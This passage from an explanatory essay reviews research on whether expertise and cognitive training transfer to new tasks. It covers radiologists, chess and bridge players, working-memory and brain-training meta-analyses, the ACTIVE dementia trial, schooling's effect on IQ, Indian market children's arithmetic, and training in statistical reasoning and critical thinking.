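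Other experiments have found an advantage for radiologists on unfamiliar material. In *An expert advantage in detecting unfamiliar visual signals in noise* (2020), ten radiologists and two groups of novices tried to detect faint textures against a background like television static. The radiologists did better in every condition on both days of testing, but they did not improve faster than the novices.

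*Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers with 107 students. In one test, people had to pick the larger of two circles, one of which looked bigger than it was because smaller circles surrounded it. The experts chose correctly 49 per cent of the time and the students 29 per cent. Both scores are below chance because the illusion pushes people towards the wrong answer. The experts also did better on two of the other three illusions, though on one of those two only when the true difference in size was large.

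If training produced this advantage, the transfer may be nearer than it seems. Radiologists regularly judge the size of a tumour or blood vessel among distracting surroundings, then measure it on the screen and see at once whether they were right. Wincza and colleagues suggest that this teaches them to ignore irrelevant context. The illusion would then share with their work the need to judge size while ignoring the surroundings, which finding Waldo does not require.

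### Who becomes an expert

Another possible explanation is that people with sharp eyes become radiologists. This selection problem affects nearly every comparison between experts and everyone else. Experts in one field may score well in another because able people entered the first field, or because less able people dropped out of it.

Wincza and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing 12 radiography students with 12 psychology students, and found no difference. With so few people, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Experts who had more years of experience, or who viewed more images each day, were also no better at resisting the illusions. This is some evidence against the view that training produced the advantage, unless most of the benefit comes early. In support of that view, Wincza and colleagues cite an experiment by Sowden and colleagues in which people who had never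 read medical images became better at telling shades apart after ten days of practice. So practice can improve basic perception, though it is unclear how much it contributed here.

Studies of chess players have the same difficulty. Gobet and Simon wrote in 1996 that the few existing studies showed no general mental advantage for chess players. Larger analyses have since found one. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In 2017 Sala and colleagues reported that chess players outscored non-players on mental tests by about half a standard deviation, or roughly seven IQ points. We can't tell from either result whether chess makes people cleverer or clever people are more likely to play chess and persist with it.

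Selection matters less when experts show no advantage. Radiologists have passed many examinations, so we might expect them to do somewhat better than average on a range of tests even if nothing carried over from their work. Yet they find Waldo no more often than laypeople, and selection is unlikely to explain that. The same goes for the chess masters Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik tested in the 1920s, who did better than a comparison group only on tests that used chess material.

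### When the rules change

An expert can also perform less well on some material within her own field. Chase and Simon's master placed 62 per cent of the pieces correctly on the original positions and 81 per cent on quieter positions from a book of puzzles. Some of the original positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he could not get the "sense" of these. He was still far better than the beginner on both sets.

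Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch studied a more drastic change in a 1992 chapter. They had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Superficial changes, such as new names for the suits, did little lasting harm to either group's play. A deeper change affected who started each round. In ordinary bridge, whoever wins a round by playing the best card starts the next one, but under the new rule, whoever played the lowest card started it. This hurt the experts more than the novices, at least at first.

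The likely reason is that experts plan several rounds ahead, and their plans depend on who will start each one. A novice who thinks about one card at a time has no plan to disrupt. The philosopher Daniel Kilov calls expertise that fails in this way brittle, and uses studies like this one to argue against the skill model of virtue. But Sternberg and Frensch measured how far each group's performance fell, and an expert's can fall further than a novice's and still be better. The experts also recovered as they got used to the new rule.

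Faloon recovered even faster. When he was given digits that could not be running times, he began converting them into times within the same session. He turned 564 into a mile in 6 minutes 4 seconds and made a mental note that he had changed it. His score would have dropped further if he had kept to his usual method.

### When experts do worse than beginners

The clearest cases in which practice leaves people worse off than beginners come from simple tasks. In a study published in 1977, Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider trained people for about 2,000 trials to spot letters from one set among letters from another. They then reversed the sets, so people had to look for the letters they had learned to ignore. Performance fell below its level at the start of training, and people needed about 2,400 more trials to reach a standard that had originally taken 1,500.

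Knowledge of a subject can have a similar effect. Jennifer Wiley (1998) gave people three words and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them. The answer for "plate", "broken" and "shot" is "glass", but someone who knows baseball well is likely to think of "home plate" first. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on these misleading puzzles than people who knew little. Their knowledge carried over to a task that was not about baseball and made them worse at it. This is called negative transfer, and it shows that expertise does not always stay within its field.

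In *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet looked for the same kind of interference within chess. They were studying the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. They showed strong players a position with two ways to win and asked for the shortest. One was a well-known five-move manoeuvre that traps the king behind its own pieces, and the other was a less familiar three-move win. Many players saw the five-move win and never found the shorter one. Players of similar strength found it much more easily when a small change to the position ruled out the familiar manoeuvre.

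When the familiar solution was present, experts performed at about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, a difference of roughly 600 rating points. A master would still play like a competent club player, well above a beginner. Stronger players were less likely to get stuck, and the very best were the least likely. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet concluded that the inflexibility of experts is partly real and partly a myth, and that it is more of a myth for stronger experts.

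In a companion experiment, the researchers tracked players' eyes. Players who had found the familiar win said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they had already found. Intending to find a better win was apparently not enough to make them search elsewhere.

### Routine and adaptive experts

In 1986, the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki explained why some experts cope with change better than others by distinguishing two kinds of expert. Routine experts carry out a familiar procedure quickly and accurately, while adaptive experts also understand why it works and can alter it or invent a new one. Two cooks might make the same sauce equally well every night. If the eggs run out, the cook who knows that eggs thicken the sauce can look for another thickener, while the other has to take the sauce off the menu.

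Hatano and Inagaki thought that people are more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varies, if they are free to experiment, and if the people around them value understanding as well as results. Someone who performs the same task under pressure for quick, correct output has little reason to ask why the method works. If a firm only checks whether the bookkeeper followed the rules, she might become a routine expert in honest accounts. She would have a better chance of knowing what to do when no rule applies if the firm expected her to explain what the rules are for.

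The evidence that expertise can transfer is promising but limited. Sam Wineburg (1998) had two historians read documents about Abraham Lincoln's views on race. One specialized in the period. The other did not, and at first he was as confused as the college students who had read the same documents, but he kept questioning his assumptions and ended with an interpretation close to the specialist's. His knowledge of how to read historical sources had carried over to a period he knew little about, but he was only one historian, and both topics were within history.

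In 2002, Susan Barnett, a co-author of the taxonomy of transfer, and Barbara Koslowski tested transfer across a wider gap. They gave unfamiliar problems about running restaurants to restaurant managers, business consultants with no restaurant experience, and undergraduates. The consultants did better than the managers. Barnett and Koslowski's explanation was that working with a variety of businesses had taught the consultants to reason about causes instead of relying on what had worked in one place. Selection could also explain the result, since consulting firms choose people who are good at solving unfamiliar business problems.

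## Training meant to raise general ability

Faloon's practice at remembering digits improved only his memory for digits. Practice that enlarged memory itself should improve everything people use memory for. Over the past 25 years psychologists have tested many programmes meant to do this, and companies have sold several of them. Like the old doctrine of formal discipline, these programmes are based on the idea that exercise can strengthen a general power of the mind. Self-control training applies the same idea to the will.

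The modern version had better evidence behind it. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) explains why researchers chose to train working memory. People who can hold and manipulate more information in mind tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence and do better at school. Reasoning problems often require keeping several items in mind at once, so a small working memory may limit a person's score, and a larger one should raise it. But a correlation between two abilities doesn't guarantee that training one will improve the other.

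### Working memory

Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues published the best-known positive result in 2008. Their participants practised a task called dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day. A square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter, and the trainee has to notice when the position or the letter matches the one from n steps earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are K, R, K, the second K is a match. The program raises n as the trainee improves.

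Four groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and each had a passive control group. Afterwards the trained people did better on intelligence tests made up of abstract patterns. The training accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in those scores, according to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. People who trained for longer gained more. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people can raise their fluid intelligence without practising the test.

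The experiment had weaknesses besides its passive controls. The group with the least training took a different intelligence test from the other three, which makes it harder to judge whether more training produced larger gains. David Moody objected in 2009 that the other groups had only ten minutes for a test that normally takes 45, so they would have had little chance to reach its hardest problems.

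Later experiments with active controls did not find the benefit. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared young adults who did 20 sessions of dual n-back with a group that did 20 sessions of tracking moving objects and a group that did no training. Both trained groups improved a great deal at their own task and kept the improvement for at least six months, but neither improved more than the untrained group on tests of intelligence, reading, speed or other kinds of working memory. If object tracking had also raised intelligence, hiding a benefit from dual n-back, both trained groups should have improved more than the untrained one on the intelligence tests. Thomas Redick and colleagues, who used visual search as the control task, also found no transfer in 2013.

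*Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects* (Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka, 2017) reports a study of 69 children aged 8 to 10, 42 of whom had ten training sessions. The training improved their working memory but not their intelligence scores, even though children's abilities are still developing at that age.

Aksayli and colleagues pooled 50 studies, with 3,059 participants, of Cogmed, a commercial memory-training programme. Its users typically spend five weeks recalling longer and longer sequences in exercises that look like computer games. They improved on memory tests, but less so when the tests were less like the exercises. The average effect on attention, intelligence, language and mathematics was close to zero.

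### Why better controls shrink the effect

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis. An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of single studies, giving more weight to the precise ones. A second-order meta-analysis averages the results of existing meta-analyses and estimates whether they differ by more than chance would produce. The paper drew on 332 samples and 21,968 people. Sala and colleagues fitted three statistical models. The first covers the effect of working-memory training on other memory tasks, and the second covers its effect on far-transfer tests such as reasoning and language. The third extends the second to include training in video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise.

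| Average effect size | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remained after both corrections. It was largest in typically developing children, at about 0.5, and much smaller in adults. Far transfer was 0.12 before the corrections, which is less than two IQ points, and nearly zero after them.

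The third column shows the effect of better controls. Hope and extra effort can raise a trained person's score on almost any test, so a comparison with passive controls counts that gain as far transfer. When both groups have worked at something demanding, most of the difference between them disappears. In typically developing children, the far-transfer average for working-memory training fell from 0.13 to 0.01. The near-transfer averages fell proportionally much less, probably because trainees had also learned methods for memory tasks that effort alone would not have taught them. Sala and colleagues doubt that even the near-transfer gains reflect a larger memory. Like Faloon, the trainees may just have become better at a particular kind of task.

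Average effects did not always shrink when studies used active controls. The average effect of action video games was 0.08 across all studies and 0.10 in those with active controls. Working-memory training in adults still showed a small effect of 0.09 before correction for publication bias.

Publication bias arises because journals and researchers prefer positive results. The typical study in this field had about 20 people per group, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is nearly 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3 with the same reliability would take about 175 people per group. When a small study reports a clear benefit, chance has therefore often inflated the result, and small studies that found no clear benefit may never be published. One way to correct for this bias is to plot each study's result against its margin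 of error and extend the trend to a margin of zero, which estimates what an infinitely large study would find.

The exact zero in the table depends partly on how Sala and colleagues chose among such corrections. When the main method found no clear positive effect, they generally took whichever estimate was closest to zero, which makes a result of zero more likely. But the uncorrected averages with active controls don't depend on that rule, and they are also tiny. When Sala and colleagues pooled all 134 samples with active controls directly, the effect was 0.03, with a plausible range of 0.00 to 0.07, the top of which is about one IQ point.

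### Chess and music lessons

Chess and music have an advantage over laboratory exercises because children may enjoy them enough to continue for years. Early reviews were encouraging. Sala and Gobet pooled 24 studies of chess lessons in 2016 and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations on school subjects and mental tests. In a 2004 experiment, Glenn Schellenberg randomly assigned 144 six-year-olds to a year of keyboard lessons, singing lessons, drama lessons or no lessons. IQ scores rose by an average of 7.0 points in the two music groups and 4.3 points in the other two. Parents reported better social behaviour only for the drama pupils.

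The average effects fell when reviewers became stricter about which studies they included. In their 2019 analysis, Sala and colleagues excluded 18 of the 24 chess studies, mostly because the children had chosen to play, the researchers had not tested them beforehand, or the results came from questionnaires. The average effect across the remaining six studies and three others was 0.13. Only three samples had active controls, and their average was 0.05. For music, the average was 0.19 across all 36 samples and 0.03 across the 18 with active controls.

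In the largest test of chess, John Jerrim and colleagues ran a trial in 100 English primary schools with about 4,000 pupils. In half of the schools, chosen at random, children aged nine and ten had up to 30 hours of chess lessons from a tutor during the school day. A year after the lessons ended, all the pupils took the national mathematics tests, and the difference between the two groups was 0.01 standard deviations. A short-lived benefit could have faded by then, but with so many pupils, a lasting benefit as large as the early reviews reported would have been hard to miss. The control schools also carried on as usual, which would normally make the chess lessons look more effective.

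### Commercial brain training

In 2010, Adrian Owen and colleagues tested brain-training games with the help of a BBC television programme. For six weeks, 11,430 adults logged on to a website several times a week. One group practised reasoning and planning, a second practised a wider mix of memory, attention and arithmetic, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The trained groups improved at their games, in some cases considerably. But they gained hardly more than the control group on tests given before and after the training, even when a test used much the same abilities as a game.

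Defenders of brain training replied that ten-minute sessions were too short and that healthy adults had little to gain. The team that ran the 2010 study later reported benefits in a study of 2,912 older adults, on mental tests and in daily activities, according to *Advancing Computerized Cognitive Training for MCI and Alzheimer's Disease*. So the 2010 result doesn't settle whether brain training helps older people.

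In 2014 about 70 scientists signed a statement saying that brain-training companies' promises went beyond the evidence. More than 100 others signed a reply that cited a long list of supportive studies. In a 2016 review of those studies, Daniel Simons and six colleagues found extensive evidence that people get better at the tasks they practise, less evidence of improvement on similar tasks, and little evidence of improvement on distant tasks or in everyday life. Many of the studies were small or had weak controls, and none met all of the reviewers' standards for good practice. That same year the makers of Lumosity, one of the most popular programmes, agreed to pay $2 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that they had deceived customers about its benefits.

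### The dispute over averages

Gobet and Sala conclude that "far-transfer effects do not exist." They think research money should go to near transfer or to other ways of improving thinking. In 2019, however, a group of 48 researchers led by Shawn Green had called for more funding. Green's group argued that programmes differ and each should have its own pattern of effects, so we can learn little about any one programme from an average over many.

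Gobet and Sala reply that someone must first show that the results differ by more than chance. They borrow an example from a statistics textbook, in which a computer simulated 30 studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer by drawing small random samples from a population where the correlation was 0.33. The correlations in the samples ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and by chance they appeared to be stronger in large organisations. In the studies of far transfer, the averages for different programmes likewise varied no more than would be expected by chance.

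They use similar reasoning against the suggestion that training helps only some people. If the true average effect is zero and some people benefit, the training must make others worse, and it is hard to see how memory exercises would lower anyone's intelligence.

This is a strong argument against an undetected large benefit, but a weaker one against a small benefit. Three samples of chess pupils are too few to show much about whether chess differs from music, and an average of 0.03 could include a programme that adds a point or two of IQ. Sala and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the programmes and populations they analysed.

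Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, present evidence that pooling two kinds of working-memory training hid a difference between them. In span training, people store a list and repeat it after a short delay. In updating training, which includes n-back, they keep replacing old items with new ones. On tests of abilities other than working memory, updating training had an average effect of 0.12 and span training of 0.01. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on more demanding tasks transfers more readily to less demanding ones than the reverse, an asymmetry that similarity between tasks could not explain by itself.

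The difference between 0.12 and 0.01 could still be due to chance (p = 0.076), and the comparison includes only 11 studies of span training. The main analysis also combines active and passive controls. Sala and colleagues also found an average of 0.12, which shrank when they removed the studies with passive controls, so the benefit of updating might shrink too. A 2015 meta-analysis of n-back training reported an effect of 0.24 on fluid intelligence, which disappeared when other researchers looked only at studies with active controls.

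Some recent trials with active controls have reported gains outside the trained task. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* reports that 29 children who had six sessions of training improved at exact calculation but not at estimating. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, older adults practised several kinds of mental control, such as switching between tasks and holding back a response, and became better at remembering to do things at the right time in a simulated week of errands. The researchers call both results far transfer, but they explain them by processes that the training and the test share. Exact calculation requires a child to keep intermediate results in mind, and an errand requires someone to keep an intention in mind while doing something else. If this explanation is right,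 the transfer is nearer than the label suggests.

It is also unclear how long such gains last. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, covers people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia. The average transfer was close to zero three months or more after training ended. Only four or five trials followed people that long, and all had some risk of bias.

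### Twenty years after the ACTIVE trial

The most striking evidence on the other side comes from ACTIVE, a trial of cognitive training in healthy older people. In 1998 and 1999, researchers in six American areas randomly assigned 2,802 people aged 65 and over to four groups. Three groups had up to ten training sessions of about an hour each over five or six weeks. The memory group learned techniques for remembering words and stories, and the reasoning group learned to find the pattern in a series. The speed group practised picking out objects that appeared on a computer screen for shorter and shorter times, including some at the edge of view. The fourth group had no training and no contact with the trainers.

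People improved mainly at what they had practised, and the gains in speed and reasoning were still measurable ten years later. There were also signs of wider benefits, as the reasoning group reported fewer problems with daily tasks and the speed group caused fewer car accidents. But the speed group had practised something quite close to noticing a car at the edge of view, so the accident result may not be very far transfer.

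Dementia is a much more distant outcome. After ten years the speed group's hazard ratio for dementia was 0.71, meaning its members developed dementia at 71 per cent of the control group's rate. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports a plausible range of 0.50 to 0.998, which only just excludes no effect.

Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, then followed 2,021 of the participants through the records of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Some of them had also had booster training, which was offered to a randomly chosen group of those who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions. They could attend up to four extra sessions about one year after the start and four more about three years after it.

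| Group | Dementia diagnosis within 20 years | Hazard ratio against no training (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 239 of 491 (49%) | |
| Speed training, everyone | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed training with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed training, eligible but no boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |

The 25 per cent lower rate in the booster group made headlines. Memory and reasoning training had no clear effect, with or without boosters. Diagnosis is a good outcome to measure in some respects, because it matters to people and the doctors who made the diagnoses had no part in the trial. Hopes about the training are also unlikely to have influenced a diagnosis fifteen years later.

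Baptiste Leurent, a statistician at University College London, set out the main objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*. None of the three training groups as a whole differed significantly from the control group. The booster group did, but it excluded everyone who had missed more than two of the first sessions, while the control group still included people who would have missed them. Those who dropped out were probably less healthy. In the speed group, 26 of the 47 people (55 per cent) who missed too many sessions were later diagnosed with dementia. Leurent also pointed out that the researchers compared six subgroups with the controls without adjusting for the chance that one would stand out by luck.

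Coe and colleagues also made a fairer comparison. Among people who had completed the first round of speed training, those assigned to boosters had a hazard ratio of 0.81 against those who were not. Boosters were assigned at random, so the two groups had no other systematic difference, but the plausible range runs from 0.66 to 1.00, which would mean no effect. The researchers did not include the booster analysis in the plan they registered in advance. They call this an oversight and note that boosters were part of the trial from the beginning. One of them, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

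A real reduction in dementia from at most 18 sessions of practice would be important, and the evidence is good enough to justify another trial. But the reduction might not be due to transfer. Physical exercise may protect the brain without teaching a mental skill, and speed training might conceivably do the same. *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (Gross, Rebok and Boot, 2019), which introduces research on the ACTIVE participants, concedes that such training usually improves neither untrained abilities nor everyday functioning.

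### What a year of school adds

School is a far larger intervention than any of these programmes, and it does raise intelligence-test scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Pupils who stay in school longer tend to have scored higher to begin with, so the studies used three methods to separate the effect of schooling from that of earlier ability.

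Some studies tested people before and after they had received different amounts of education, and gave an estimate of about 1.2 points per year. Others used changes in the law that made a whole generation stay at school longer, and gave about 2.1. The rest compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had a different number of years in class. These gave about 5.2, but they measured the effect in childhood, when it may be larger or just more recent.

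Sala and colleagues argue that if years of demanding lessons raise general ability only modestly, a few weeks of brain training can hardly do more. But schooling's effect of two IQ points a year may not be small. If the gains accumulated over ten years, they would total 20 points, more than a standard deviation. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether the gains do accumulate.

A higher score does not show that general ability has risen, because only specific skills may have improved. Psychologists infer general ability because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If schooling raised it, scores should go up on all kinds of tests, and most on those that depend on it most. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary checked this with 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a range of tests at about 70. After allowing for the scores at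 11, they found that people with more education did better on some tests and not on others. A model in which education improved specific skills fitted the results better than one in which it raised general ability.

Schools directly teach vocabulary and arithmetic, which many intelligence tests include, and they give pupils years of practice at sitting still and answering questions on paper. The Scottish result comes from one group of people, and nobody assigned them to different amounts of schooling. Still, it suggests that school may raise IQ scores by teaching many specific skills that the tests measure, rather than by strengthening one general ability.

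## School knowledge and critical thinking outside the classroom

If schools raise test scores by teaching many specific skills, the choice of skills matters, because some are useful in far more situations than others. Latin verb endings help only with Latin. Subtraction works on prices, goals and days of leave, and the rule that a few cases make weak evidence applies to medicines as well as restaurants. A pupil can use a widely useful skill outside school without having become more intelligent in general, but she has to remember it and see that it applies.

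### The forces on a tossed coin

In a study reported in 1982, John Clement asked engineering students to draw the forces on a coin that had been tossed straight up and was still rising. Ignoring the air, only gravity acts on the coin once it has left the hand, so the correct drawing has a single arrow pointing down. Most students added an arrow pointing up, which some explained as the "force of the throw". About nine in ten made this mistake before taking introductory physics, and more than seven in ten still made it afterwards. In *Cognitive science and science education*, Susan Carey tells readers who have studied physics and still share the beginner's intuition not to worry, because its persistence is part of what she wants to explain.

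Many students who give such answers can solve the standard numerical problems in their textbooks. A student can calculate how high the coin will rise by putting numbers into a formula, without asking what is pushing it. So the coin problem may not show a failure of transfer, because the students had perhaps never learned the idea that it tests.

The mistake may also be less common now. In *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022) gave a slightly altered version of the problem to 644 students at six American universities who had studied forces. A smaller share drew the upward arrow than in Clement's study. On a similar question about a pendulum, an earlier study had found the mistake in 63 per cent of drawings, while Robertson and colleagues found it in at most 14.5 per cent. They can't say why, but all the courses in their study drew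 on research into how students misunderstand physics. If that is the reason, addressing the mistaken idea directly works better than relying on practice at calculation to remove it.

### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Children who work in Indian markets are a better test, because they have clearly mastered the skill in one setting. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,436 children working in Kolkata and Delhi markets and 471 Delhi schoolchildren with no selling experience. Researchers posing as customers asked the market children for odd amounts of two goods, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and paid with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out both prices, add them and give change.

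In Kolkata, at least 95 per cent of the children got each sale right by their second try, mostly in their heads. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children school arithmetic problems. Only 32 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, although most had stayed at school long enough to learn how. The schoolchildren in Delhi had the opposite difficulty. Their "sales" in the table took place in a pretend market.

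| Task (Delhi) | Market children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales; schoolchildren could use paper and take their time | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Sales in a later study; schoolchildren had a time limit and no paper | 85% | 10% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about shopping, no paper, first try | 36% | 1% |

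The title of the paper is a little too strong. The schoolchildren got about 96 per cent of answers right when the researchers described imaginary sales and let them use paper, so they could apply school arithmetic to selling vegetables. But they could not do so quickly or in their heads. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing down eight 24s and adding them, whereas a market child was more likely to turn 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. The market children's skill was also somewhat flexible, since 88 per cent of those in Delhi still got the right answer when the researchers changed the price of something they sold.

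The study did not randomly assign children to markets or schools, and the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead, so experience may not explain all of the difference. Banerjee and colleagues did rule out some other explanations. Encouraging the market children made them less anxious but no more accurate, and offering the schoolchildren rewards did not help either. Banerjee told MIT News that the revelation for him was how badly market children who attend school do there "despite being extraordinarily good at mental math".

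Hints made no difference to either group. Unlike Gick and Holyoak's students, who only needed reminding, these children probably lacked the method needed in the other setting, or had only half learned it. Market children facing a school problem tended to fall back on written procedures they had never mastered.

### Twenty-five minutes on the law of large numbers

The best evidence that people can carry a method of reasoning into new subjects comes from training in statistics. According to the law of large numbers, the larger a random sample is, the more closely it is likely to resemble the population it came from. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught this rule to adults and high-school students and then gave them everyday problems. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides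 that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. A good answer is that the old man has seen far more results.

Some of the 347 participants learned the rule by reading about it and watching an experimenter draw samples of red and blue gumballs from an urn. Others read three worked examples about measurable things, such as sporting results. A third group did both, which took about 25 minutes.

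| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One-sentence definition of the rule | 44% |
| Rule and gumballs | 56% |
| Worked examples | 54% |
| Both | 64% |

Among answers that used statistics, the share that did so correctly also rose, from 54 per cent with no training to 71 per cent with both kinds of training. People who had seen only examples about measurable things improved just as much on problems about slot machines and matters of taste, such as which college a student would like better. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, it again made no difference whether the examples came from the same kind of problem as the test.

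Fong and colleagues warned against expecting this everywhere. Their categories were very broad, and people took the test straight after the training. The test booklet also told trained people that the law might help, the kind of hint Detterman objected to. The hint alone can't explain the trained group's better results, because people who got little more than a definition of the law and encouragement to use it did no better than people who got nothing. In 1991 Fong and Nisbett found that, after two weeks, trained people reasoned as well as before about the subject used in their examples. They had got worse at applying the rule to a different subject, but were still better than people without training.

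In the most convincing experiment, students had no hint that the questions were connected with their statistics course. Fong and colleagues randomly picked 193 men from the class list of an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan. They telephoned half of them in the first week of term and half in the last, and said they were surveying students' opinions on sports. Nobody suspected a connection with the course. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. Many students said something like "he's resting on his laurels". A statistical answer is that an outstanding season usually includes some luck, so the next one will probably be closer to the player's normal standard.

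At the start of term 16 per cent of students gave a statistical explanation for the rookies, and at the end 37 per cent did, still a minority. On a question about why early-season batting averages are so high, the figure rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Answers to two other questions, about a squash tie-breaker and about whether marriage harms athletes' performance, did not improve, and the researchers could not explain why. They called only students who were taking statistics, so other courses may have contributed to the gains, and the lecturer may have used baseball as an example. Even so, the students were at home, thinking about sport, and had no reason to think they were being tested. Few transfer experiments make the test so different from the lesson.

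### What graduate students learn to notice

In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett asked whether years of training in one subject change how people reason about other subjects. They tested students at the start of graduate programmes in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at Michigan, and tested many of them again two years later. In one question, a mayor boasts that crime has fallen by 12 per cent since an unpopular police chief took office. The fact that most weakens the boast is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two nearest comparable cities. To see this, a student needs to understand the idea of a control group but doesn't need to know anything about policing.

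Psychology and medical students improved at questions of this kind and at statistical ones, but law and chemistry students did not. Psychology, medical and law students also improved on problems about conditional rules, such as which health forms an airport official must check to make sure everyone entering the country has been vaccinated against cholera. Chemistry students did not improve on these either. All four groups gained a little in verbal reasoning, so the other differences are unlikely to be due to some groups' general ability growing faster. The pattern fits what each subject teaches. Doctors and psychologists constantly deal with uncertain evidence, and lawyers deal with permissions and obligations, while first-year chemists rarely need either kind of reasoning.

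Lehman and colleagues concluded that a modest version of the doctrine of formal discipline is correct, in which students learn particular rules that apply widely but don't strengthen any general power of the mind. The evidence is limited, though. The students chose their own subjects, only 18 chemists and 24 psychologists took the second test, and the differences between subjects on the conditional problems could be due to chance. The test was also a booklet of puzzles given at a university, so it was closer to coursework than an argument in a bar about the police chief would be.

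### Courses in critical thinking

Many schools and universities try to teach good reasoning as a subject of its own. In 2015 Philip Abrami and colleagues pooled 341 results from experiments on such teaching and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations on standardised tests of general critical thinking. That is a respectable gain, and much larger than the far-transfer effects of brain training. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all seemed to help.

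However, the tests often resemble the lessons quite closely. In the Watson-Glaser test, one of the best known, people read short passages and judge, for example, whether an inference follows or whether an argument is strong. A student who has spent a term on similar exercises is doing them again with new content, which is fairly near transfer. Her score doesn't show whether she would question a statistic that supports her own political party when no one has asked her to evaluate anything.

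In 2016, Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel used 71 reports to estimate that students' critical-thinking scores rise by about 0.59 standard deviations over four years of college, though newer studies showed smaller gains. Without a comparison group of young people who did not go to college, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from growing up. Huber and Kuncel doubted that colleges should devote more time to general critical thinking at the expense of more specific skills.

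Results are less encouraging when people have to build an argument themselves. In 1985 David Perkins, who co-wrote the overview of transfer discussed earlier, reported that years of high school, college and graduate school made little difference to how well people argued about everyday issues, such as whether a deposit on bottles would reduce litter. In a 2018 experiment, Lara van Peppen and colleagues taught Dutch students to avoid common errors of reasoning. The students improved at the types of problem they had practised, but not at new types that called for similar reasoning.

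The psychologist Daniel Willingham argued in 2007 that such failures are to be expected, because thinking critically about something depends on knowing about it. A teacher can tell pupils to consider a war from several points of view, but they can't do so if they know nothing about its causes. Knowledge also helps people see past the details of a problem to its structure. Willingham describes an experiment in which students had to work out how a treasure hunter could find his way out of a cave. About 75 per cent of the American students, who had probably grown up with Hansel and Gretel, suggested leaving a trail of sand, compared with 25 per cent of the Chinese students. The Chinese students did better on a problem that resembled a Chinese folk tale.

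The cave problem can also be read as a success for transfer, since the Americans applied a story from early childhood to a puzzle they met as adults. The telephone survey raises a similar question for Willingham. Students applied a rule from a statistics class to baseball, so the rule was not tied to one subject. But the researchers had left out men who said they knew little about sports. Their result shows that people can apply a general rule in a field they already know, while Willingham's argument is mostly about unfamiliar fields.

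### Judging claims about health in Uganda

The largest trials of critical thinking in schools have focused on claims about health treatments. In 2016 a team led by Allen Nsangi ran a trial in 120 primary schools in central Uganda, with more than 10,000 children, most of them aged 10 to 12. Half the schools, chosen at random, received a comic-strip textbook and taught nine lessons on judging such claims. One lesson was that a person who recovers after taking a remedy might have recovered without it. The other schools carried on as usual.

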